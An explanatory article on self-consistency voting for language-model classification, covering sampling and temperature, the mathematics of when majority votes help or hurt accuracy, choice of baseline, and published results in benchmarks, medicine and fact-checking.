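# Self-consistency voting in LLM classification: when sampling several answers is worth the cost

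## What is self-consistency voting?

Self-consistency voting is a way to get a more reliable answer from a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A program sends the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how each response is generated, and returns the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google Research proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), mainly for arithmetic and commonsense puzzles. It applies directly to classification, where every answer must come from a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, four exam options, or thirty product categories.

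Self-consistency voting needs no training, labelled data or second model, but it requires several calls to the model instead of one. Since 2022, it has become less clear whether the extra calls are worth it. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) attributes the method to a weakness of older models, whose outputs were often inconsistent. On newer models, it found that the gains level off early and, in some configurations, turn into losses.

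### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text to continue (the prompt), it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. A program picks one of the four, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

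There are two basic ways to pick. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.33 comes up in about one run out of three. A setting named temperature controls how random the draw is: the program divides every score u by the temperature T before applying the softmax, so that the probability of token i becomes

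p(i) = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

In the toy example the effect looks like this:

| Next token | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

As T approaches zero the top token takes all the probability, which is why people use "temperature 0" and "greedy decoding" interchangeably.

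A language model can classify text by predicting the next token. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, give the model an unfinished sentence about the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. A user can also ask for a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before its answer. The label then depends on the reasoning, and sampled reasoning differs from run to run, so the label can differ too. The success probability, q, of an item (a text or question to classify) is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. An item with q = 0.9 gets a wrong label in about one run out of ten.

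### The procedure, on one customer message

1. Send the same prompt K times at a temperature above zero, with no run able to see another.
2. Find the label in each response.
3. Convert each label to a standard form, so that "Complaint." and "complaint" count as the same answer.
4. Count the labels and return the one with the most votes.
5. If two or more labels share the lead, apply a tie rule chosen in advance.

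Suppose a shop sorts messages into "complaint" and "not complaint", and a customer writes: "I ordered the kettle three weeks ago and the tracking page still shows 'preparing'. When will it ship?" With K = 3, a prompt that asks for reasoning might produce the following.

| Sample | Reasoning, in brief | Last line of the response | Standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three weeks is a long wait, and "still" signals annoyance | The answer is Complaint. | complaint |
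| 2 | The customer asks for a date and criticises nothing | Label: not a complaint | not complaint |
| 3 | The order is late and the customer wants it resolved | \*\*complaint\*\* | complaint |

"Complaint" wins by two votes to one. Its vote share, the fraction of samples that chose the winning label, is two thirds.

A vote can go wrong at steps 2 and 3. A program that only searched each response for the word "complaint" would find it in all three and record a unanimous result. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) uses a more careful sequence: strip stray punctuation, look for a structured "answer" field, try to match an option letter or the exact option text, look for a prefix such as "Answer:", and finally try an exact or approximate match against the label set. Responses that fail every step go into the category "other". Failures are rare on simple formats. In *Disentangling Question,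 Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), 1.5% of 345,600 multiple-choice responses contained no option that the program could extract, rising to 4.2% for the worst model. That study scored such responses as wrong. A voting program could instead discard them, but if it discards one of three responses, only two votes remain and they can tie.

With two labels, an odd K rules out ties. Liu (2026) shows in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that for every even K, the last call adds no accuracy if a fair coin breaks ties. With two calls, both are right with probability q², they split with probability 2q(1 − q), and the coin picks the right answer in half of the splits, so the total accuracy is q² + q(1 − q) = q, the same as for one call. With three or more labels, ties can occur even when K is odd, since three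 samples can name three different labels. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, break ties in favour of the response to which the model gave the highest total log-probability. Where a commercial model hides its probabilities, they ask the model to choose between the tied answers.

With more than two labels, a label can also win with a plurality, which is more votes than any other label has, rather than a majority, which is more than half the votes. If five samples split two, one, one and one, the leading label wins with 40% of the vote. The correct label can therefore win even when most samples are wrong, provided that the wrong samples are spread across several labels. This can't happen with two labels, because all the wrong samples choose the same one.

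### Many reasoning paths, one answer

The idea behind the 2022 proposal is that a hard question usually has several lines of reasoning that end at its one correct answer. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that faulty lines of reasoning, by contrast, are less likely to agree on where they end. If so, the interesting quantity is the total probability of an answer over every path that leads to it. Writing r for a reasoning path and a for an answer,

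P(a | prompt) = Σ_r P(r, a | prompt)

There are too many reasoning paths to list, so self-consistency voting estimates each answer's total probability across them. It samples several paths with their answers, discards the paths, and counts how often each answer appears. The most frequent answer is the best guess at the one with the highest total probability.

Greedy decoding can miss that answer. Suppose the model could reason about the kettle message in only four ways. One path, with probability 0.35, ends in "not complaint", and the other three, with probabilities 0.25, 0.22 and 0.18, end in "complaint". A decoder that follows the most probable path returns "not complaint", although "complaint" has a total probability of 0.65. A vote over enough samples returns "complaint".

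Voting cannot beat greedy decoding in the long run if the prompt asks for only the label and the label is a single token, because there are no reasoning paths to sum over. Greedy decoding already returns the most probable label, and a vote over many samples converges on that same label. Voting can still beat a single random sample.

Even with reasoning, the method assumes that a model capable of a task gives the correct answer more often than any incorrect one, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) state in *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models*. The procedure does not check this assumption. They also note that the method suits simple outputs such as labels and numbers, where it is obvious whether two answers match.

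Giving every sample one equal vote can work as well as weighting the votes by the probability the model assigns to each response. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods using PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and adjusted the probabilities for response length. Both methods scored 80.7% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The adjusted probabilities were nearly equal across responses, whether right or wrong, so weighting made little difference to the vote.

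### What the 2022 experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested language models of 20 to 540 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 40 responses at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 and chose the most common answer. They repeated the whole experiment ten times and compared the average accuracy with that of a single greedy answer with a chain of thought.

The method became famous for its results in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems with open numerical answers, it raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. The same model gained less on tasks with fixed options: 6.4 points on StrategyQA (yes/no questions), 3.9 on ARC-challenge (science questions) and 2.5 on CommonsenseQA. In arithmetic, larger models tended to gain more than the smallest one. The authors advised starting with 5 or 10 samples, since accuracy usually levelled off quickly.

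A smaller set of experiments, run only on PaLM-540B, comes closest to everyday text classification. In ANLI, e-SNLI and RTE, which test natural language inference, the model reads a premise and decides whether a second statement follows from it. In BoolQ, it answers yes/no questions. Wang and colleagues do not restate the number of samples for these tasks.

| Task | One answer, no reasoning | One answer, chain of thought | Vote | Gain over chain of thought | Gain over no reasoning |
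|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 78.5 | +9.7 | +9.4 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 55.8 | 58.9 | 64.5 | +5.6 | +8.7 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 63.4 | +2.8 | +7.6 |
| e-SNLI | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 | +7.4 | +2.6 |
| RTE | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| BoolQ | 71.3 | 74.2 | 78.4 | +4.2 | +7.1 |

On e-SNLI and RTE, asking for reasoning made the model worse by about five points, and most of the gain from voting only made up for that loss. Voting improved on a single chain of thought by more than 7 points on both datasets, but it improved on the plain prompt by only 1.5 points on one and 2.6 on the other. All of these models are now several generations old, so these early figures are a poor guide to what the method adds today.

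### Methods that resemble it

Other techniques also generate several answers and return one, and their results do not transfer to self-consistency voting.

A model ensemble combines votes from different models. This can help because the models may have different blind spots, but weak models can outvote a strong one. When Wang and colleagues combined votes from PaLM-540B and the smaller LaMDA-137B on GSM8K, a math benchmark, accuracy was 36.9%, compared with 56.5% for a single greedy answer from PaLM-540B alone. The same thing can happen in classification.

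Voting across prompts uses one model but varies the wording of the question or the order of the worked examples in the prompt. It is meant to reduce the effect of phrasing, whereas self-consistency voting keeps the prompt fixed and addresses the randomness of sampling. On ARC-challenge, LaMDA-137B scored 55.1% with one greedy answer, 57.0% with a vote over 40 orderings of the examples, and 59.8% with a self-consistency vote over 40 samples.

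In best-of-N sampling, a second model trained to score responses rates each one, and the highest-rated response wins even if all the others disagree with it. Wang, Wang and Huang compared this method with voting on small open models, drawing eight responses per question for the vote. With Llama-3.2-3B on the five-option algebra problems of AQuA, best-of-N scored 67.7% and voting scored 61.8%. Voting did better with Phi-3 on ARC-challenge, scoring 90.1% compared with 86.4% for best-of-N.

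### A gain over what?

The voting gain is the accuracy after voting minus the accuracy of a single answer, in percentage points. Researchers use two kinds of single answer as the baseline.

Some studies compare the vote with one greedy answer. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), for instance, compares a vote over up to 20 samples at temperature 0.7 with one deterministic output. Other studies compare the vote with one random sample, drawn with the same settings as the votes. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) does this for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, comparing the vote of three runs with a single run. The expected accuracy of one random sample, or single-call accuracy, is the average of q over all items. Liu's mathematics also starts from this average.

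The choice can change the verdict. Wang and colleagues ran the 20-billion-parameter model UL2 on AQuA and obtained 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% with one random sample and 24.9% with a vote over five. Voting therefore gained 5.2 points or 1.3 points, depending on the baseline. The remaining 3.9 points are what the user loses by switching from greedy decoding to sampling, and the vote has to earn them back before it shows any profit. (UL2 was barely better than guessing among five options, and the five-vote score varied by 2.6 points between repetitions, so the smaller gain may be nothing at all.)

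The direction of the difference also varies by model. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding with the average of 32 samples at temperature 1 on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with a chain of thought. Greedy decoding was 2.5 points better for Yi-1.5-6B, 2.9 points worse for Llama-3-8B, and within 0.2 points for GPT-4-Turbo. A reported gain of two points could therefore come entirely from the choice of baseline, so it means little unless the author names that baseline.

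The right baseline for a deployment decision is the single call the user would otherwise make. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), which deals with mathematics and code, assumes that someone with one attempt per problem would decode greedily, and this assumption is also sensible for classification. A single random sample is the fair comparison for a system that already runs at a higher temperature, or for isolating the effect of counting votes.

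Greedy decoding on commercial services does not always give the same output for the same prompt. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Accuracy on some tasks differed by 5 to 15% between the best and the worst run. Much of the variation in wording did not affect the answer. On one task, GPT-4o never produced identical text in all ten runs, yet the extracted answer was the same in all ten for 95.2% of the questions. The variation disappeared when the researchers ran a small Llama model on their own hardware without speed optimisations, which suggests that it comes from the way services process many requests at once. When a vote is compared with a single greedy run on a hosted model, a gain of a point or two may be noise in the baseline,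 so it helps to repeat the greedy run a few times first.

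## Why does voting correct some answers and spoil others?

Voting makes the final label more likely to be the model's most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the model usually labels an item correctly, voting removes its occasional errors. If it usually labels the item incorrectly, voting removes the correct answers that a single call would sometimes have given.

### Three votes on one item

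Take a task with two labels and an item with success probability q. Three votes return the correct label if at least two of the samples are correct. All three are correct with probability q³. Exactly two are correct with probability 3q²(1 − q), because the wrong sample can be the first, the second or the third. The total is

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³

Subtracting q, the accuracy of one sample, leaves the gain from voting on that item:

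3q² − 2q³ − q = q(1 − q)(2q − 1)

Neither q nor 1 − q can be negative, so the gain has the same sign as 2q − 1, positive when q is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. The gain is zero at q = 0 and q = 1, where every run gives the same result, and at q = 0.5, where a majority of three runs is right half the time, as a single run is. The largest gain is about 9.6 points, near q = 0.79, and the largest loss is the same size, near q = 0.21.

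| q | One sample | Three votes | Change, one to three | Five votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40.0% | 35.2% | −4.8 | 31.7% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 60.0% | 64.8% | +4.8 | 68.3% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 80.0% | 89.6% | +9.6 | 94.2% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 95.0% | 99.3% | +4.3 | 99.9% | 100% |

Voting removes most of the errors at q = 0.95, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.7%. At q = 0.8, it raises accuracy by more but removes only about half of the errors.

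Further votes bring less. Two extra calls change the result of a three-way vote only if the first three split two to one and both new samples side with the minority. A wrong result becomes right this way with probability 3q(1 − q)² × q², and a right result becomes wrong with probability 3q²(1 − q) × (1 − q)². The difference between them is

3q²(1 − q)²(2q − 1)

The gain from going from three calls to five is the gain from going from one to three multiplied by 3q(1 − q), which never exceeds three quarters. At q = 0.8, the first step adds 9.6 points and the second adds 4.6. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) gives the general formula for every later pair of calls. The factor 2q − 1 appears each time, so with two labels, each added pair moves an item's accuracy in the same direction as the first pair did.

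As the number of votes grows, the result settles on the answer the model gives most often. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats the vote as a Monte Carlo estimate of the model's answer probabilities, so drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't improve the probabilities themselves.

### A test set of 1,000 items

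Real datasets mix easy and hard items. Suppose a two-label task has 1,000 items in three groups. The model is almost always right on 800 of them, right more often than not on 100, and wrong more often than not on the last 100. The table shows how many correct answers to expect.

| Items | q | One sample | Three votes | Five votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.98 | 784.0 | 799.1 | 799.9 | 800 |
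| 100 | 0.7 | 70.0 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 30.0 | 21.6 | 16.3 | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | | **88.4%** | **89.9%** | **90.0%** | **90.0%** |

Three votes raise accuracy by 1.5 points, all from the 800 easy items, where the expected number of wrong answers falls from 16 to about one. Voting has no net effect on the other two groups combined, because it adds 8.4 correct answers at q = 0.7 and removes 8.4 at q = 0.3. For any number of votes, the gains in a group at q exactly offset the losses in an equally large group at 1 − q.

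Accuracy cannot rise above 90%, no matter how many calls the user pays for. Correcting the remaining 100 items would require a better prompt, a better model or a human.

Voting changes many more answers than the average gain shows. If a program compares one sample with a separate vote over three new samples, the vote corrects about 55 of the 1,000 answers in this example and spoils about 40. The help rate is 5.5% and the harm rate is 4.0%, for a gain of 1.5 points. Much of this change is due to chance. An item with q = 0.7 can be right in the single call and wrong in the vote, even though voting improves its odds.

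### Why repeated votes are worth less than they seem

The usual argument for majority voting is the Condorcet jury theorem. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. For a model with 88.4% single-call accuracy, the formula for three votes predicts 96.3% accuracy, but voting reached only 89.9% in the 1,000-item example.

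The difference arises because errors are independent only for a given item. One call doesn't affect the next, but across the dataset, a wrong answer is evidence that the item is hard, so the next answer to the same item is more likely to be wrong too. In the example, a second sample is correct 93.5% of the time if the first was correct, but only 49.7% if the first was wrong.

The gap between those two figures, about 0.44, is the correlation between the correctness of two calls on the same item, written ρ (rho). It can also be calculated from the spread of q across items. If μ is the single-call accuracy,

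ρ = variance of q / (μ(1 − μ))

ρ is 0 when q is the same for every item. It is 1 when the model gets some items right every time and the rest wrong every time, and voting then changes nothing.

A common rule of thumb converts ρ into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of calls. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, uses this formula for repeated attempts at mathematics problems and notes that at ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6 votes. In the 1,000-item example, three calls are worth about 1.6 votes, and no number of calls is worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

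The formula comes from statistics on averages. It gives the number of independent measurements that would produce an equally precise average, not the accuracy of a vote. Voting can improve accuracy on one dataset and reduce it on another, even when both have the same single-call accuracy and ρ. The following pair, with a single-call accuracy of 80% and ρ = 0.5, comes from extreme cases that Liu constructs in the paper on two calls.

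| Dataset | One sample | Three votes | Unlimited votes | Effective votes from three calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ninths of items at q = 0.9, the rest always wrong | 80.0% | 86.4% | 88.9% | 1.5 |
| Two thirds of items always right, the rest at q = 0.4 | 80.0% | 78.4% | 66.7% | 1.5 |

Voting gains 6.4 points in the first dataset, where the model tends to favor the correct answer on uncertain items, and loses 1.6 points in the second, where it tends to favor a wrong one. The formula is useful as a warning of diminishing returns, but it can't predict the size of a gain or even whether voting will help or hurt, because the number of effective votes is the same in both datasets.

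### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Accuracy over a whole dataset can also change direction as the number of calls grows. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of this effect. They ran GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice versions of four datasets and averaged each result over 1,000 runs. For one dataset, AVERITEC, the model decides whether a claim is supported, is refuted, has conflicting evidence, or lacks enough evidence. On its 500 claims, voting accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000.

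One explanation is that extra calls help on easy items and hurt on hard ones, at different speeds. On one easy claim, GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict in 67% of calls, so a large vote was almost certain to get it right. On one hard claim, it gave the correct verdict in 34% of calls and the same wrong verdict in 56%. Voting over three calls lowers the chance of a correct answer on that claim from 34% to about 31%, and a very large vote is almost certain to be wrong.

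Chen and colleagues also simulated two-label datasets with two levels of difficulty. One of their combinations has easy items at q = 0.85 and hard items at q = 0.4. If 60% of the items are easy, the three-vote formula and its extensions give these accuracies:

| Votes | Easy items (60%) | Hard items (40%) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
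| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 26.7% | 70.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

By five votes, accuracy on the easy items has almost no room to improve. The hard items are closer to an even split, so their vote takes longer to settle and accuracy on them keeps falling. Overall accuracy therefore peaks at five votes and ends up seven points below where it started. Accuracy typically rises and then falls when the items that voting hurts are closer to q = 0.5 than the items it helps. In another simulation, with q = 0.65 and q = 0.1, accuracy fell at first and rose later.

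Single-call accuracy therefore does not reliably predict how voting will affect accuracy. Liu plots five two-label populations that all start at 75% accuracy. As the number of votes increases, accuracy stays level in one, falls quickly in another, rises slowly in a third, rises and then falls in a fourth, and dips before climbing above 75% in the fifth. A result for three votes may not hold for 30, so it needs to be tested there, and three votes may still improve accuracy even if a test finds no gain at 30.

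### More than two labels

With more than two labels, a plurality is enough to win, so q = 0.5 no longer separates the items that voting helps from those it hurts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, state that with unlimited votes, the vote is reliably right only if no answer is more probable than the correct one. If a wrong answer is exactly as probable, the outcome is still down to chance. In a four-label task, q = 0.3 is enough if the other three labels share the remaining probability equally, but q = 0.45 is too low if one wrong label has a probability of 0.5.

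The spread of the errors also matters in small votes. If q = 0.4 and a random draw breaks ties, the accuracy of three votes depends on how the other 60% of the probability is distributed among the wrong answers.

| Where the wrong answers go | Three votes | Change from one sample |
|---|---|---|
| All to one label | 35.2% | −4.8 |
| Evenly to two labels | 42.4% | +2.4 |
| To so many labels that no two ever match | 49.6% | +9.6 |

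The model is right equally often in all three rows, but voting lowers accuracy by almost five points in the first row and raises it by almost ten in the last.

Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) give another example in *Which Answers Agree?*. A log holds 20 answers to one question, eight of them correct, and a program draws nine of the 20 at random and takes a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different.

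On average, 3.6 of the nine sampled answers are correct. If the wrong answers are all the same, the correct answer needs at least five votes to win, which is uncommon. If the wrong answers are all different, each gets only one vote, so the correct answer wins with two. Even with one vote, it ties with the other eight answers and has a one-in-nine chance of winning if ties are broken at random.

A fixed set of labels limits how widely errors can spread. Gui and colleagues prove that voting accuracy is lowest when all the wrong answers share one label and highest when they spread as evenly as the label set permits. If the question in the 20-answer example has four options, the 12 wrong answers are most evenly spread with four on each wrong option. Voting accuracy is then 70.3%, well below 97.8%. This is one reason to be cautious about applying results from mathematics to classification, since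 a wrong answer in mathematics can be almost any number and two mistakes rarely match. With only two labels, all wrong answers must share the same label, so q alone determines the result.

In everyday classification, errors often concentrate on one similar label. A model that misreads a message about a refund will probably choose "billing" rather than "technical support" or "careers". A 30-label task can therefore behave like a two-label task on the items the model tends to get wrong. Logs should record the label chosen each time, because a record of only right and wrong answers does not show whether the wrong answers share a label.

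### Labels without reasoning

When each label is a single token and the prompt asks for no reasoning, greedy decoding already returns the label that a vote converges on. In the 1,000-item example, greedy decoding gets the 800 easy items and the 100 with q = 0.7 right and the 100 with q = 0.3 wrong, so it scores 90.0% with one call per item. A three-sample vote scores 89.9% with three calls per item. Voting looks useful only when compared with a single random sample, which scores 88.4%.

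Greedy decoding is the best choice for a model with calibrated probabilities, meaning that labels it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. On two-label items where the top label has a probability of 70%, greedy decoding is right 70% of the time, one random sample is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and a majority vote over three samples is right 61.4% of the time. Sampling and voting do worse because they sometimes choose the less probable label, which spoils a correct answer more often than it fixes a wrong one.

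There are two exceptions. A small vote can beat greedy decoding if the model slightly favors the wrong label on a large share of items. In the mix of easy and hard items above, greedy decoding would score 60.0% and five votes 71.1%, because the vote gets some of the hard items right by chance. Such a model is badly calibrated because, on the hard items, it assigns a 60% probability to labels that are never correct.

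The other exception occurs when labels span several tokens. Suppose the model gives "refund" a probability of 40%, "card fee" 25%, "card fraud" 20% and everything else 15%. If "card" is a token, it has a 45% chance of coming first, so greedy decoding picks it and then produces "card fee". A vote would converge on "refund". Replacing the labels with single letters or digits avoids the problem at no extra cost.

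Voting can help more when the model writes a chain of thought, because greedy decoding then follows only one of many reasoning paths. Wang and colleagues expected problems that require more deliberate analysis to have a greater variety of useful reasoning paths. By that logic, voting should help little when the right label is obvious at a glance, even if the prompt asks for reasoning.

Most of the useful randomness is in the reasoning, and little is left by the time the model reaches the label. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked models to rate or compare chatbot responses and recorded the probability of each possible verdict. For GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, writing a short explanation before the verdict narrowed the spread of those probabilities in all 12 comparisons. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on RewardBench,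 a collection of response pairs with known human preferences, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each vote therefore needs a newly sampled chain of thought, because resampling only the final token after the same reasoning would return the same label nearly every time.

Their work also suggests a cheaper option when a service returns token probabilities, because one call without reasoning already gives the answer probabilities that a vote would estimate from samples. For labels with a natural order, such as scores from 1 to 9, these probabilities are more useful than the winning label alone. When GPT-4o scored responses without writing explanations, it picked the preferred response on RewardBench 84.0% of the time if the researchers compared its most probable scores, and 88.0% if they compared its average scores. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 72.2%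 and 79.3%. A vote converges on the most probable score, so a user who samples several numerical ratings should probably average them instead of taking a vote.

In *VAA-CSEC*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the role of reasoning by training the same model twice, once on examples with a chain of thought and once on examples without. The task was to correct errors of meaning in Chinese sentences. The outputs were whole sentences, so only the mechanism carries over to labels. With greedy decoding, the version without reasoning did better. As votes were added, its gains levelled off, while the reasoning version kept improving and overtook it. After a further stage of training, the version without reasoning produced nearly identical outputs each time, even at temperature 1.0. With 32 votes, it scored 43.2 on the study's measure of correction quality, compared with 47.7 for the reasoning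 version.

### How often voting does harm

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, counted the answers that voting corrected and spoiled. They tested two very small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B (about half a billion and one billion parameters), each in a 16-bit version and a compressed 4-bit version. For 200 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, they compared one greedy answer with a vote over five samples at temperature 0.7. The answers were open-ended, so the rates do not transfer to classification. In both settings, though, the gain from voting is the share of answers it corrects (the help rate) minus the share it spoils (the harm rate).

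| Model | Benchmark | Greedy | Five votes | Help rate | Harm rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit | GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% | +1.5 |
| Qwen, 4-bit | GSM8K | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% | +4.0 |
| Gemma, 16-bit | GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% | +7.0 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | GSM8K | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% | +2.5 |
| Qwen, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% | +1.5 |
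| Qwen, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% | −3.0 |
| Gemma, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% | +5.5 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | +2.0 |

In the first row, voting changed the correctness of 22.5% of the answers, but the net improvement was only 1.5 points. The results with and without voting therefore differ considerably for a user who cares which items are wrong, and not only how many.

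The one net loss could be due to chance. On 200 problems, a help rate of 4% and a harm rate of 7% mean that voting corrected eight answers and spoiled 14. If voting were as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one, a split at least this uneven would still occur more than a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues also drew only one set of samples in each setting. Voting spoiled some correct answers in all eight settings, so that finding is secure, but the overall loss in one of them needs to be replicated.

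Their breakdown of the spoiled answers fits the earlier point about scattered votes. Across the two benchmarks combined, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes in 80 to 90% of these cases. In 42 to 67% of them, the correct answer was among the five samples but lost. An answer can also win with so few votes in a task with many labels, but not in a task with two, where the winner always has at least three of the five votes. The harm rates led the researchers to test a rule for skipping the vote on some problems.

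Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four fixed options per question. Each model answered every question at least 64 times at temperature 0.7. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a vote over 64 answers with that of one randomly chosen answer.

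| Model | Average, one sample | Average, 64 votes | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average because the gains, though fewer, were larger. Suppose a model answers three questions. On two of them, it gives the correct answer in 20% of samples and a particular wrong answer more often, so a vote over many samples always fails and each question loses 20 points. On the third, it gives the correct answer in 50% of samples and every other answer is much less common, so the vote always succeeds and the question gains 50 points. Average accuracy rises from 30% to 33.3%. In Bahuguna's data, the largest losses on a single question were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

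These figures come from a case unfavourable to voting. Both models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so on many questions the correct answer was not the model's most likely one. The count also treats all declines equally, so a question that falls from 2% to zero counts as much as one that falls from 45%. For Qwen, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49.5% to 63.6%, so it is less certain than for Llama that voting hurts a majority of questions.

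Voting might spoil fewer answers relative to a greedy baseline, because when the model favours a wrong answer, the greedy answer may already be wrong. Voting should also hurt a much smaller share of items on a task that the model does well. In the 1,000-item example, where a single sample is right 88.4% of the time, voting lowers the expected accuracy of only 10% of the items.

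## How much accuracy has voting added in classification tasks?

On tasks with fixed labels, most measured gains from voting are between zero and three percentage points. The largest occurred when researchers prompted the model to reason before answering. A few experiments found losses, but most were small enough to be due to chance.

A rough test can help distinguish a real gain from luck. Let d be the number of items that voting changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If both directions are equally likely, the net change will usually stay within twice the square root of d. When 100 answers change, for example, a net gain of fewer than 20 could easily be luck. Few studies publish d, but readers can use the net gain to calculate how small d would have to be for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

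### Early results in medicine and fact-checking

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, tested voting on Flan-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. They sampled 11 chains of thought per question and compared the vote with a prompt that gave worked examples and asked for no reasoning. Voting scored more than 7 points higher on MedQA, which has four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, but lower on PubMedQA, where the model answers biomedical research questions with yes, no or maybe.

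In both comparisons, the vote used reasoning and the baseline did not, so voting may not account for the whole difference. On MedQA, though, a single chain of thought did no better than the plain prompt, so voting must have added at least 7 points over a single chain. That is a net gain of about 89 of the 1,273 questions, more than chance would usually produce even if voting had changed the result on every question.

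The loss on PubMedQA may come from the reasoning. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 73.2% on PubMedQA when it answered directly and 55.6% to 66.2% with five different reasoning prompts. Voting over reasoned answers starts from that lower accuracy. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) gives a more direct comparison for Med-PaLM 2, which scored 79.8% on PubMedQA with a single run and 81.8% with 11 samples. That gain is 10 of the test set's 500 questions, and it would be distinguishable from chance only if voting changed whether the answer was correct on fewer than about 25 questions.

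The effect of voting also varied by subject. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), the preprint of the Med-PaLM study, compares voting with a single chain of thought on medical exam questions. Voting raised Flan-PaLM's accuracy from 77.0% to 80.4% in clinical knowledge but lowered it from 75.0% to 74.0% in medical genetics.

Results were less favourable in fact-checking. In *Global-Liar*, Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) asked 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to label news statements as true, false or unclear, without explaining their answers. They ran each statement five times and counted the vote as correct only if at least three answers were right. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of items given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of items deserving the label that get it). On 300 statements at temperature 0, voting and a single answer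 differed in F1 by at most about half a point in each of five model versions.

Voting brought no improvement at any temperature up to 1.0. Above that it generally helped, because single answers became less reliable, with a marked drop between temperatures 1.5 and 2.0. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was an exception, as its single answers stayed reliable even at 2.0. Voting was correcting errors that a user could have avoided by keeping the temperature low. Mirza and colleagues recommend using one answer at a low temperature.

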